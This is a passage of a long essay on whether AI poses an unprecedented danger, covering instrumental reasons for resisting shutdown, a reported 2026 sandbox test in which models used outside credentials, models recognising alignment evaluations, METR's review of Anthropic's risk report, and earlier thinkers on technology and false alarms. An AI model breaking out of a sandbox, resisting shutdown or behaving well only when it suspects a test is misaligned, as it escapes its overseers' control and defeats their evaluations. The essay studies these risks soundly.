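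Part of Samuel's refutation still applies to programs made this way. Everything a trained system does has causes in its design, its data and the way its developers scored it, and a company can't excuse itself by blaming the machine. But Samuel also said that a machine's intentions are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified, and that is no longer true. He chose his program's goal, and the program could weigh only a fixed set of features of the game. Developers of a language model choose the text and the scoring method, then run tests to find out how the model behaves. No one intended the attacks in 2026, and no one could have derived them from the instructions using a rule someone had written. Researchers had partly hoped for this kind of surprise. Mendon-Plasek, in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, finds that people who worked on machine learning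 in the early 1950s often justified it by its capacity for originality.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for sugar because sweet food was full of energy, which helped them pass on their genes. Their descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. The taste served reproduction in the conditions that produced it, but no longer reliably did so once people could make whatever they liked. An AI system that learned to earn its trainers' approval might likewise have aims that match theirs only while it has few other options. Its good behaviour in training would not show whether its aims would still match theirs when it had more.

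The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised this comparison in *AI is easy to control* (2023). Evolution could not look inside a brain, choose what an animal experienced each day, or directly correct a bad habit, whereas developers can do all of these with a neural network, at least to some extent. Today's models also usually understand what people mean. A model asked how to get £200 will not arrange the death of the user's son, as happens in the monkey's paw story that Wiener used to warn about literal-minded machines. His warning and some of the older examples in the literature on AI risk would lead us to expect much worse.

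This is progress on Wiener's problem of wording. It is weaker evidence about motives, because someone can understand what people want and still exploit them, as a con artist does. The record so far also comes from systems that people can still retrain when something goes wrong.

A machine can have a reason to resist being switched off even if it has no survival instinct. Russell's example is a robot whose only objective is to fetch the coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. The same goes for a machine that is trying to cure cancer or make paperclips. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so a machine could seek them without the resentment that drives Čapek's robots.

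The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested this idea in "Instrumental Divergence" (2024) by asking what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that it would have some tendency to protect its existing desires, leave less to chance, and prefer choices that keep more options open, but no general tendency to gather resources or improve itself. He concluded that the case for expecting catastrophe from this source is weak. Developers don't choose aims at random, either. The coffee robot has some reason to resist being switched off, but fighting its owner is dangerous, and it would usually do better to let him switch it off, since it might get another chance to fetch the coffee later.

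So the premise is much more plausible for open-ended aims than for small tasks. This is only somewhat reassuring, because people can make a lot of money from an agent that can run a business for years, earning as much as it can and dealing with whatever gets in its way.

**One attempt or many.** Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people must succeed on the first try. Engineers normally learn from crashes, but nobody could learn from a failure that killed everyone. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects the opposing arguments. It classifies them by the error each supposedly makes, so it is hardly neutral, but some of the arguments are good. The AI researcher Rohin Shah expects AI systems to fail in small ways before they fail in ways that could cause extinction, and expects developers to learn from the small failures. He put the chance of things going well by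 default at about 90%. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that this is not necessarily so, which is true, but Shah claimed only that it was likely.

Shah's hope is justified only if the small failures resemble the large ones and tests show how a system will behave when its actions have real consequences.

### What tests of current models have found

Butler was writing about steam engines, and Wiener and Samuel had only a draughts program to argue about. Developers can now put a capable system in a tempting situation and observe what it does.

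Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) that Anthropic had placed Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that the company had deliberately weakened. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 3.3% for another recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour by the new model in high-stakes settings as low.

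The fall from 39% to 3.1% is what Shah would have hoped for, because a developer found a fault while it was still easy to fix and the later model shows much less of it. The percentages are weak evidence of how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use, since the scenarios and the weak sandbox were designed to provoke it. They also measure conduct rather than aims. A model that takes a file from outside the sandbox may be finishing its task by the shortest route, like one of Wiener's literal-minded machines, rather than scheming.

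The same model said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own trials of a pre-release version. It reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

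A model can notice a test without cheating in it, and a test may be easy to recognise just because it is artificial. But police can learn little about how fast people drive elsewhere from their speeds past a camera that nearly all of them have seen. Similarly, a model that behaves well because it has good aims would get the same score as one that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. Yudkowsky and Soares made this argument about training, and it now applies to the tests as well.

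None of the older writers discussed here had to deal with this difficulty. Samuel's program had no way of telling a test from any other game, so it chose its moves the same way in both. People who assess other people have always faced the difficulty, which is why employers ask for references as well as interviews. The nearest equivalents for AI are monitoring a system while it is in use and looking inside its network for signs of what drives its behaviour, but neither is yet reliable enough to resolve the difficulty.

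In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and not because of safeguards or alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

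METR's judgement is fairly good news about 2026 and counts against the view that current models are about to take over. It does much less to refute the argument in the two books, because the risk was low mostly for want of the superior ability described in the fourth premise, and the premises about aims remained open. Samuel had offered a permanent reassurance, that a machine could have no intentions but its programmer's, whereas METR's judgement depends on what models can't do and has to be checked again each time a company trains a stronger one.

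## Claims that the threat is without precedent

Many of those who warn about AI call the danger unprecedented, partly because people might have no chance to learn from the failure if a stronger model did turn out to be dangerous. But writers have been saying since 1945 that technology has put humanity in an entirely new position. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) quotes Norbert Wiener's 1948 description of automatic machines as "another social potentiality of unheard-of importance for good and for evil". He said "another" because the atomic bomb had already made people think in such terms. The same language is easily applied to other dangers, and the Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) rereads the philosopher Günther Anders's writings on the bomb with "climate" in place of "atom".

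People who call a danger unprecedented may mean that the harm would be larger than any before it. The Second World War, which killed some 70 million people, was unprecedented in this way, and a worse war would be too. They may instead mean that the harm would be irreversible, or that it would destroy something that makes us human, perhaps while leaving everyone alive and well.

The size of a catastrophe is easy to confuse with its permanence. Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it lay between the two wars, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and might have descendants for millions of years. Killing the last 1% adds very little to the number of deaths but accounts for almost all of the permanent loss.

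### How people came to think that humanity could end

The idea that humanity could die out is fairly recent. In *X-Risk* (2020), the historian Thomas Moynihan separates it from religious prophecies of the end of the world, in which God judges humanity and history reaches its goal. After an extinction, the universe continues with no one left to care. Educated Europeans long assumed that nature would not let humanity disappear permanently. The French philosopher Denis Diderot granted that people might die out, but expected them to reappear after some millions of years. Such views became harder to hold after 1796, when Georges Cuvier showed that some fossil elephants belonged to species that no longer existed. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), a plague leaves one survivor.

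Émile Torres, who co-wrote *The TESCREAL Bundle*, puts more weight on later dates in *Human Extinction* (2023). Torres argues that people took extinction seriously only once they could see a believable way for it to happen and fewer of them trusted religion to rule it out. In the 1850s physicists worked out that the universe was running out of usable energy and that the earth would one day be too cold for life, but this end was far off and people would not be its cause. In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat about 80 miles away, and it became plausible that people might wipe themselves out. People added asteroids and giant volcanoes to the known threats in the 1980s, and new technologies around the turn of the century. Skidelsky notes in *What we should tell our grandchildren about AI* (2023) that phrases like "existential risk"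 have become steadily more common in books since the early 2000s.

These are histories of an idea, mostly as educated Europeans and Americans held it, and a danger can be much older than the idea of it. Asteroids have threatened life for as long as life has existed, but scientists did not propose until 1980 that one had killed the dinosaurs. Only the evidence of the risk was new then, whereas the hydrogen bomb created a new danger.

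### Anders on making and imagining

Anders, who had fled Germany in 1933, thought the bomb had started a new age. In *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956), he divided history into three chapters. In the first, all men are mortal. In the second, which began with the Nazi death camps, all men can be exterminated. In the third, mankind as a whole can be exterminated. In his view, people used to die within a larger world that might remember them. If everyone dies, he wrote, "Nothing ever was" will replace the old saying that there is nothing new under the sun, because nobody will be left to record that anything happened.

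Anders's explanation of how this could come about is now his best-known idea. He called it the Promethean gap, which Fuchs describes in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* as the distance between what people can produce and what they can imagine it doing. Anders said that we can mourn one victim but not a million, and that we have scruples about killing one man, fewer about shooting a hundred, and none about bombing a city. On this view, the worst acts are the easiest to commit, and the division of labour makes them easier still, because each worker does a small job conscientiously and nobody sees the whole. Anders added that officials were handing their responsibility to electronic machines that compare profits with losses. These machines treat every loss as finite, so they cannot account for the end of the world.

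There is good evidence that people's feelings about a harm do not grow in proportion to its size. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

Anders was less convincing when he said that a minor participant in a vast system cannot have a conscience about what the system does. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, was such a participant, but he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and reported the warning as a false alarm.

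Anders wanted people to exercise their imaginations until they could feel the size of what they had made. Such imagining may have helped a little. Two weeks after Petrov's decision, Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". In 1987 he signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles, though he had many other reasons for signing it.

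By 1980 Anders had extended the gap to computers. Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* quotes his complaint that a computer can produce more data in a second than a thousand people could use in a thousand hours. AI seems to widen the gap in a different way from the bomb. We know what a hydrogen bomb would do to Chicago but fail to feel it. Nobody may be able to say what a swarm of AI agents is doing, which would leave nothing definite to imagine.

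### Heidegger's greater danger

Anders had studied with Martin Heidegger, who thought fear of the bomb distracted people from something worse. On 30 October 1955, Heidegger spoke at a celebration of a local composer in Messkirch, his home town. He had recently read a prediction by the American chemist Wendell Stanley that life would soon be in the hands of chemists, who would break down, build up and change living matter as they pleased (Denker, 2020, *Martin Heideggers Festrede Gelassenheit*). Heidegger said that an "uncanny change" would come over the world "precisely if the hydrogen bombs do not explode" (translated by Seeburger, 2025, in *Nuclear Echoes*).

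Heidegger feared most for people's ability to think. He used the term calculative thinking for planning, measuring and looking for results, as when an engineer works out how much electricity a river could supply. In meditative thinking, a person asks what it means to see a river as a supply of electricity. Heidegger believed that if calculative thinking drove out meditative thinking, people would have thrown away what makes them human. But in the address, published in English in *Discourse On Thinking*, he said that it would be foolish to attack technology blindly. He wanted people to use their devices while keeping some inner distance from them.

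Heidegger's claim that losing meditative thought is a greater danger than extinction is hard to defend. Extinction would also end meditative thought, and if people only stopped reflecting, their grandchildren might start again. He could still have called the loss of reflection the greater danger if he thought it far more likely, or thought an unreflective humanity would be worse than none, but he argued for neither.

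Heidegger's habit of looking for one essence behind everything technical made him a poor judge of the relative size of dangers. In a 1949 lecture, he called mechanised farming in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. Denker defends him by saying that "the same" does not mean "equal". Denker may be right, but anyone comparing dangers needs the differences that Heidegger's approach leaves out.

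In the part of the address that appears in *GA16*, a selection from his collected works, Heidegger traces the technical attitude to seventeenth-century Europe rather than to the atomic age. He therefore places the great break in history some three hundred years earlier than Anders does.

Heidegger's prediction about biology has held up better than his ranking. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The power Heidegger feared now exists, at least in a crude form, but few people have wanted to use it.

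### Jonas's argument for heeding the worse forecast

Hans Jonas, another former student of Heidegger's, turned the claim of novelty into an argument about how people should act. *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1973) starts with a chorus from Sophocles's *Antigone* that marvels at how man crosses the winter sea, snares the birds and wears away the earth with his ploughs, but also calls the earth deathless and unwearied. The Greeks believed that nothing people did could harm nature as a whole, so they applied morality only to how people in the city treated one another.

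According to Jonas, all earlier ethics suited this situation. "Love thy neighbour" concerns someone alive now and within reach. The effects of a good or bad act appear quickly, so an ordinary person can foresee them without scientific knowledge, and nobody blames him for effects generations later. Earlier ethics also assumed that human nature would stay the same.

He argued that modern technology has overturned these assumptions. Its effects spread around the planet and last for centuries, and many are irreversible. They also accumulate, so people who act later do so in a world unlike the one in which the process began, and they can learn little about it from past experience.

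The history of CFCs illustrates Jonas's point, though he did not use this example. Chemists developed CFCs around 1930 to replace the poisonous gases then used in refrigerators. They seemed harmless, and manufacturers later put them in spray cans too. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Nobody who bought a refrigerator or a can of hairspray had wronged a neighbour, and no single can had done measurable harm.

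Jonas concluded that people have a duty to find out the distant effects of their actions. But the power to act grows faster than the power to predict, so they can never fully carry out this duty, and their ignorance becomes a reason for restraint.

Jonas also thought that older moral rules could not explain why humanity should continue at all. Immanuel Kant's test asks whether you could will, without contradicting yourself, that everyone acted on your principle. A generation that used up everything and left no successors might pass, because the idea of humanity ending contains no contradiction. Jonas therefore proposed a new command, to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". By "genuine" he meant more than survival, and he also worried about drugs that make schoolchildren want to learn, electrodes that pacify the aggressive, and the redesign of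 future people's genes.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas added a rule for uncertain cases: give more weight to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of bliss. He argued that a huge project has many more ways to fail than to succeed, and that mistakes in technology are more dangerous than those in evolution because technology moves in far larger steps. Large projects also gather momentum, which makes them hard to correct later. Above all, Jonas held that nobody may risk the existence of humanity to make life better, because that existence does not belong to them. He allowed such a risk only to prevent a supreme evil. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, says that scholars generally regard Jonas's book as the foundation of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should restrain a suspected danger before they have proof of it.

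### The victims of caution

Caution can also cause deaths. Germany began closing its nuclear reactors in earnest after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and burned more coal in their place. The economist Stephen Jarvis and two colleagues estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Jonas could reply that his rule concerns threats to humanity as a whole, which a reactor accident is not. That answers the objection, but it also means the rule doesn't apply to most decisions about technology.

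The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more damaging objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that a strict precautionary principle forbids everything, because every course of action carries risks and so does doing nothing. Suppose a government has to decide whether to allow much stronger AI. The worst forecast if it agrees is that a misaligned system kills everyone, and the worst if it refuses is that terrorists kill everyone with an engineered virus that the AI could have stopped. The principle then forbids both allowing the AI and refusing it. Similarly, the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes the danger of AI very seriously, writes that a permanent freeze on technology "would probably itself be an existential catastrophe", because humanity would never fulfil its potential. *Frankenstein in Fact and Fiction* (Skidelsky, 2024) quotes this as an example of logic without common sense. But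 someone who thinks a permanent freeze would be disastrous can still favour a long delay.

The two forecasts need not be equally likely. Humans have survived for about 300,000 years without AI, so natural disasters are very unlikely to wipe us out in the next ten years. If the other man-made dangers are also small over that period, delaying AI adds little to the risk of extinction, though people whom AI could have cured may die. Comparing the risks this way is reasonable, but it requires the probability estimates that Jonas hoped his rule would make unnecessary.

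Biologists tried a delay in 1974, when they voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, at a conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed on safety rules and resumed work. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) compares this case with AI. The epidemics that some had feared never came, and by 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by altered bacteria. The pause did little harm and ruled out no later work. It was easier to arrange than a pause in AI would be, because most of the scientists worked in universities and few had commercial rivals.

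Jonas doubted that democracies could show such restraint for long, because governments answer to the living: "The non-existent has no lobby". In his book he even considers whether a well-meaning tyranny, or a useful lie, might do better. Dinneen argues that Jonas meant these passages to frighten readers into changing while they can still choose to. The idea is still dangerous, because the unborn cannot contradict a ruler who claims to speak for them.

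### Bill Joy and the missing society

In April 2000 *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. The article made fears about AI respectable among people who had never read Wiener, partly because Joy clearly was not opposed to computers, though he quoted Kaczynski at length.

Joy argued that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines on the scale of molecules) were more dangerous than nuclear weapons. To make a nuclear bomb, a country needs rare materials and large plants that other countries can watch. Joy expected small groups to be able to misuse the new technologies with little more than knowledge. Self-replication worried him most, because a bomb "is blown up only once" but one robot can become many. He wanted people to give up research into the most dangerous kinds of knowledge.

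Weapons that copy themselves had some precedent. In 1763 British officers at Fort Pitt gave Native American envoys blankets from a smallpox hospital. But the officers could only spread a disease that already existed in nature, whereas Joy feared that people would design new ones.

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a scholar of information and society, replied to Joy within weeks and accused him of tunnel vision. They said he had projected each technology to its endpoint as if governments, courts, markets and protesters would do nothing in the meantime. Their main example was genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable until public opposition in Europe put the companies on the defensive. They also thought that molecular machines were a long way off, and that robots and software agents lacked the social abilities needed to replace people.

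Joy's fears about nanotechnology now look the weakest. No one has built a machine that turns its surroundings into copies of itself, and in 2004 Eric Drexler, who had made that danger famous, wrote that molecular manufacturing would not need such machines. Joy was closer to right about biology. By 2018 a Canadian team had reported building horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Many companies that sell DNA now check their orders for dangerous sequences, the kind of response Brown and Duguid said Joy had left out. But in most places the checks have been voluntary, so a careful criminal could look for a company that doesn't check.

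Brown and Duguid's own example, genetically modified crops, has held up only in part. Europe still grows very few of them, but Thomson reports in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* that 80–90% of American corn varieties are genetically engineered. Public opposition determined where the technology was adopted but did not stop it. Brown and Duguid's doubts about the social abilities of software seem to have held up even less well, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that, in typed conversations, AI changed people's minds more than elite human debaters did.

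Joy's contrast with the bomb only partly fits modern AI. Training a leading model is rather like enriching uranium, because it takes enormous numbers of specialised chips in data centres that governments can find, but a finished model can be copied in a few hours onto some hard drives. Society therefore has its best chance to respond before a dangerous model exists, when the evidence that it will be dangerous is weakest. Brown and Duguid were right that people respond to threats, but somebody has to raise the alarm first, as Joy was doing.

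### Does AI open a new period?

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord dates the present era from 16 July 1945, when American scientists tested the first atomic bomb. He argues that humanity's power to destroy itself has been growing faster than its wisdom since that day. He counts AI as part of the same era.

Ord's choice of 1945 is odd given his own figures. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, at about 1 in 6. He gave nuclear war only 1 in 1,000, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, misaligned AI 1 in 10, and all natural dangers together 1 in 10,000. These are one careful person's judgements, not measurements, but they imply that nuclear weapons, which opened the era, contribute very little to its danger. Later research gives some support to the low figure for nuclear war. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues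 estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, because smoke would block the sunlight that crops need. That would be by far the largest disaster in history, but it would leave survivors, so Anders's third chapter may have begun later than he thought.

The bomb and AI also have a common origin. According to Skidelsky, MANIAC, one of the earliest electronic computers, was first used for hydrogen bomb calculations. And with both technologies, each government fears what its rivals will do if it holds back.

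Thomson points out that the nuclear powers found a simple rule, never to use the weapons again, whereas no similar agreement exists for newer technologies. The rule worked partly because an explosion is unmistakable and a bomb does nothing until somebody sets it off. AI is in constant use, and people disagree about which uses are dangerous. Several people in the history of nuclear weapons, such as Petrov, also could have passed on an alarm and decided not to. A misaligned AI system could act without anyone in a position to make such a decision.

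The fear of harm this large and permanent dates back to the start of the nuclear age, since people were already discussing the end of humanity in the 1950s. The way AI would cause such harm would be new, provided that AI systems can pursue their own aims well enough to defeat people, which no system has yet shown it can do.

### Why each claim can be true

Wiener, Anders, Jonas and Joy all announced that humanity had entered an unprecedented situation. Each could have been right at the time, just as the Chrysler Building was the tallest building in the world when it opened in New York in 1930, and the Empire State Building was a year later. Situations can keep becoming unprecedented if people gain new powers and keep the old ones. In 2026, for example, it is true that the world has never before contained hydrogen bombs, made-to-order viruses and AI agents all at once.

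The risks also add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that hydrogen bombs bring a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe from which nobody recovers. Over a century that comes to about 10%. If engineered viruses and AI each add an independent risk of the same size, the total rises to about 26%. Yet the chance of no such catastrophe in any ten years would be 97%, so each new warning could be correct and still look foolish a decade later. Jonas thought it unjust to mock people whose warnings had helped to prevent the harm. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes his remark that it would be "the height of injustice" to deride alarmists afterwards because things had not turned out so badly. This defence fits Molina and Rowland, since governments did phase out CFCs and the ozone layer is recovering, but it doesn't cover people who warned of a danger that never existed.

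Protection against these threats accumulates too. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 today. Vaccines now take months to develop instead of years, and in 2022 an American spacecraft pushed a small asteroid into a different orbit. Whether the total danger is rising depends on whether the threats or the protection grows faster, and the novelty of the latest technology doesn't settle that.

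Jonas wrote that technological change now moves through "none but unprecedented situations". If he was right, calling AI unprecedented tells us very little, since the same is true of other modern technologies. The claim is more useful when it is tied to a specific protection that is being lost. Hydrogen bombs ended the protection that people used to get from being far from the fighting. Cheap DNA synthesis is weakening the protection that came from needing a large laboratory. AI could weaken people's power to obstruct a harmful plan by refusing to help with it.

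## The argument that past alarms were false

Many people who hear that AI is an unprecedented danger reply that they have heard this about other technologies, and that the world is still here. Spelled out, their argument runs:

1. Earlier technologies set off alarm much like the present alarm about AI.
2. Those alarms proved false.
3. AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter.
4. So the alarm about AI is probably false too.

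It is sensible to judge a new alarm by the record of earlier ones. People step into a lift without inspecting the cable because lifts have always carried them safely. And since the argument concludes only that the alarm about AI is probably false, the mere possibility that AI is an exception doesn't refute it. A critic has to show that past alarms were more accurate than people remember, or that AI should be compared with different cases.

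### The people who make the argument

James Lewis, in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, calls the fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, published the paper. In 1964 the *New Republic* announced an age of famine, but Lewis says an age of obesity came instead. In the early 1970s writers said the earth could not sustain four billion people, but it now has eight billion.

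Two of Lewis's cases support this argument less well. He thinks that nuclear weapons really could have destroyed whole societies, and that people have imagined other technologies as similar threats ever since. This plausibly explains the fear, but it also means that at least one of the alarms was true. He also mocks a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, on the grounds that Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. But 7 million is roughly the number of deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was not far off.

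*Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, a 2023 paper by Grady and Castro for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, describes a cycle of alarm over new technologies. At first only inventors and specialists know about a technology, then campaigners raise the alarm, and threatened industries, politicians and journalists join in. The public tries the technology, finds it useful and stops listening, and the campaigners move on. Their examples are printed books, recorded sound and film. In the 1920s newspapers blamed jazz for murders and suicides, and a physician at Heidelberg blamed it for tooth decay. Grady and Castro conclude that lawmakers should put off any rules aimed at generative AI (systems that produce text, images and music) until the hysteria fades.

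Two writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also appealed to the past in the autumn of 2026. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, says that history is a helpful guide to times that can feel unprecedented, and that it shows technology making lives better. Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, says that people have found ways to deal with such concerns without shutting down innovation. Huddleston's claim is different because it implies that the earlier dangers were real.

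Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) is more careful, and concedes that each prediction of doom deserves its own evaluation. But it points to a suspicious pattern. People first expected nuclear bombs to end civilisation by explosive force, then by fallout, then by blocking out the sun. They expected industry to ruin the world through overpopulation, then through exhausted mines and pollution, then through heat. If people keep a conclusion while their reasons for it change, those reasons may not be what convinced them. Marie Boran's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* cites George Gaskell of the London School of Economics, who reported in 1999 that the amount of media coverage predicted public fear of genetically modified food, while the actual risk did not.

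Past false alarms support a narrower conclusion than the sceptics draw. If people become afraid whether or not there is a danger, their fear is little evidence either way, and finding out whether AI is dangerous still requires examining AI itself.

There have also been fewer comparable alarms than it seems. Boran says that people have met new technology with overblown existential panics throughout human history, but one example Boran mentions, the Victorian belief that cycling would give women "bicycle face", was not an existential fear. Palladium finds no popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation until after the First World War. On that account, alarms comparable to the fear of extinction by AI go back about a century, and there have been perhaps half a dozen.

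### Orben's cycle

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben gives a fuller explanation of why alarms repeat. She compares her fellow researchers to Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder up a hill for ever. She describes a four-stage cycle of fear that new media harm the young.

In the first, a technology spreads fast and people connect it with whatever already worries them about children. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. In 1935 the director of the Child Study Association of America called radio an intruder that no lock would keep out. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and judged more than half severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. She wrote that many took them in "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink".

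In the second stage, politicians take up the cause, which makes them look like champions of children and is easier than fixing schools or poverty. They then leave scientists to find an answer. When Americans worried that television was making teenagers violent, a government task force reviewed the research and named violent programmes as a major contributing factor, although important studies had found no such effect.

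In the third stage, the scientists start from scratch by asking whether the technology as a whole harms children in general. After some years they find that the effect depends on the child and the programme, and that unhappy children may be seeking out the technology rather than being made unhappy by it. Researchers on radio and film had begun to separate children by age and temperament before 1945, but those who studied smartphones began again by asking whether phones cause depression.

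In the last stage, the findings come too late to guide policy, a newer technology arrives, and everyone turns to that.

Orben explains well why the research keeps restarting. The field has no shared theory of how media affect people, so researchers treat each device as a new subject, and earlier results don't seem to apply. But her account doesn't establish whether a given fear is true. People stopped worrying about radio mainly because they began worrying about television, not because anyone had shown that radio was harmless.

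A panic can end without anyone finding out whether it was justified. In the 1920s many Americans saw the car as a killer of children, and some cities put up monuments to the dead. The outcry faded, but cars still kill about 40,000 Americans a year. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023) reports that people worry less about a technology corrupting the young if they grew up with it themselves, but acknowledges that a truly dangerous one could still appear. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) suggests that some moral worries about AI will subside as those about portable cameras did. Perhaps they will, but people also get used to real losses, and few now expect to walk through a city without being recorded.

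Orben herself thinks it is only a matter of time before someone invents a seriously harmful technology. By the time a technology's harms are clear, people have usually built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. She therefore suggests that governments act on incomplete evidence, watch what happens, and correct their mistakes.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The second premise is an empirical claim, and Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tested something close to it in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They collected 88 cases in which someone had accused governments of regulating a danger that did not exist, and found the accusation correct in four.

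The result depends on how Hansen and Tickner chose and judged the cases, which they explain in detail in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and asked experts in industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks for examples. Most of the list came from a handful of publications, several by well-known critics of regulation. The list was therefore far from a random sample of alarms and, if anything, should have included an unusually high share of false ones.

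They then checked each case against the conclusions of international scientific bodies or, where there were none, against those of national agencies and published research. A case counted as a false positive only if the authorities had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not there.

About a third of the 88 supposed false alarms turned out to be real risks. Critics had said, for example, that acid rain did little or no harm to American forests, but a federal research programme found that it had damaged sensitive spruce and fir forests high in the eastern mountains. The evidence on about another third was still uncertain. Most of the rest were alarms that no government had acted on, or cases in which the critics had considered only one of several risks. The four false positives were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin,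 American reluctance to allow food irradiation, extra planting to guard against a corn disease that did not return, and a campaign against swine flu.

More than 4 of the 88 alarms were false in the ordinary sense. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was classed as an "unregulated alarm" because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, but it was false, and it did harm by frightening parents out of vaccinating their children. Some of the undecided cases may turn out false too. One was the claim that mobile phones cause brain cancer, and a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the researchers used questionable criteria and labelled highly uncertain risks "real". Even if we lower their figure to allow for this, many of the alarms that sceptics had picked out as false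 were true. This refutes Lewis's claim that all of them were wrong, but it doesn't show that most alarms are right.

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu that resembled the flu of 1918, and one died. Officials knew that a major epidemic had followed every previous new strain, so the government set out to vaccinate the whole country. It reached 40 million people, some of whom died from the side effects, but the epidemic never came. The officials panicked because they relied on too short a record and assumed that the next case would fit it. Sceptics about AI reason the same way when they argue from past false alarms that there is no need for alarm now.

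Other alarms have never been tested. People who expected a nuclear war to starve billions were predicting what would happen if countries fought one, and no two countries have done so. Palladium nevertheless lists nuclear war among the disasters that failed to arrive.

### Machines and work

The sceptics' argument is strongest against the fear that machines will leave people without work. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) traces such worries back to the Industrial Revolution. In a summary of the paper, Mokyr and Vickers conclude that technology raised living standards and that the predictions of calamity largely failed. Two centuries of machinery have not produced permanent mass unemployment. Machines made goods cheaper, people bought more of them and spent what they saved on other things, and unforeseen kinds of work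 appeared.

Lewis goes further and says the fear has been wrong every time. Mokyr and colleagues more cautiously allow that machines may cause unemployment and greater inequality in the short run, even if everyone gains later. The short run can last a working lifetime. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Weavers who worked handlooms at home did far worse, and one who said in 1812 that machines would ruin him was right, even if they made his great-grandchildren richer. In Bolton, these weavers' weekly earnings fell from about 25 shillings in the early 1800s to less than 10 by the 1820s.

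Musicians who feared that records would take their jobs were also partly right. Grady and Castro call this fear clearly unfounded, since live music survived. But after sound films arrived in 1927, American cinemas dismissed most of the musicians who had accompanied silent films, about 22,000 by their union's count. Live music as a whole later recovered, but most of the work went to other musicians.

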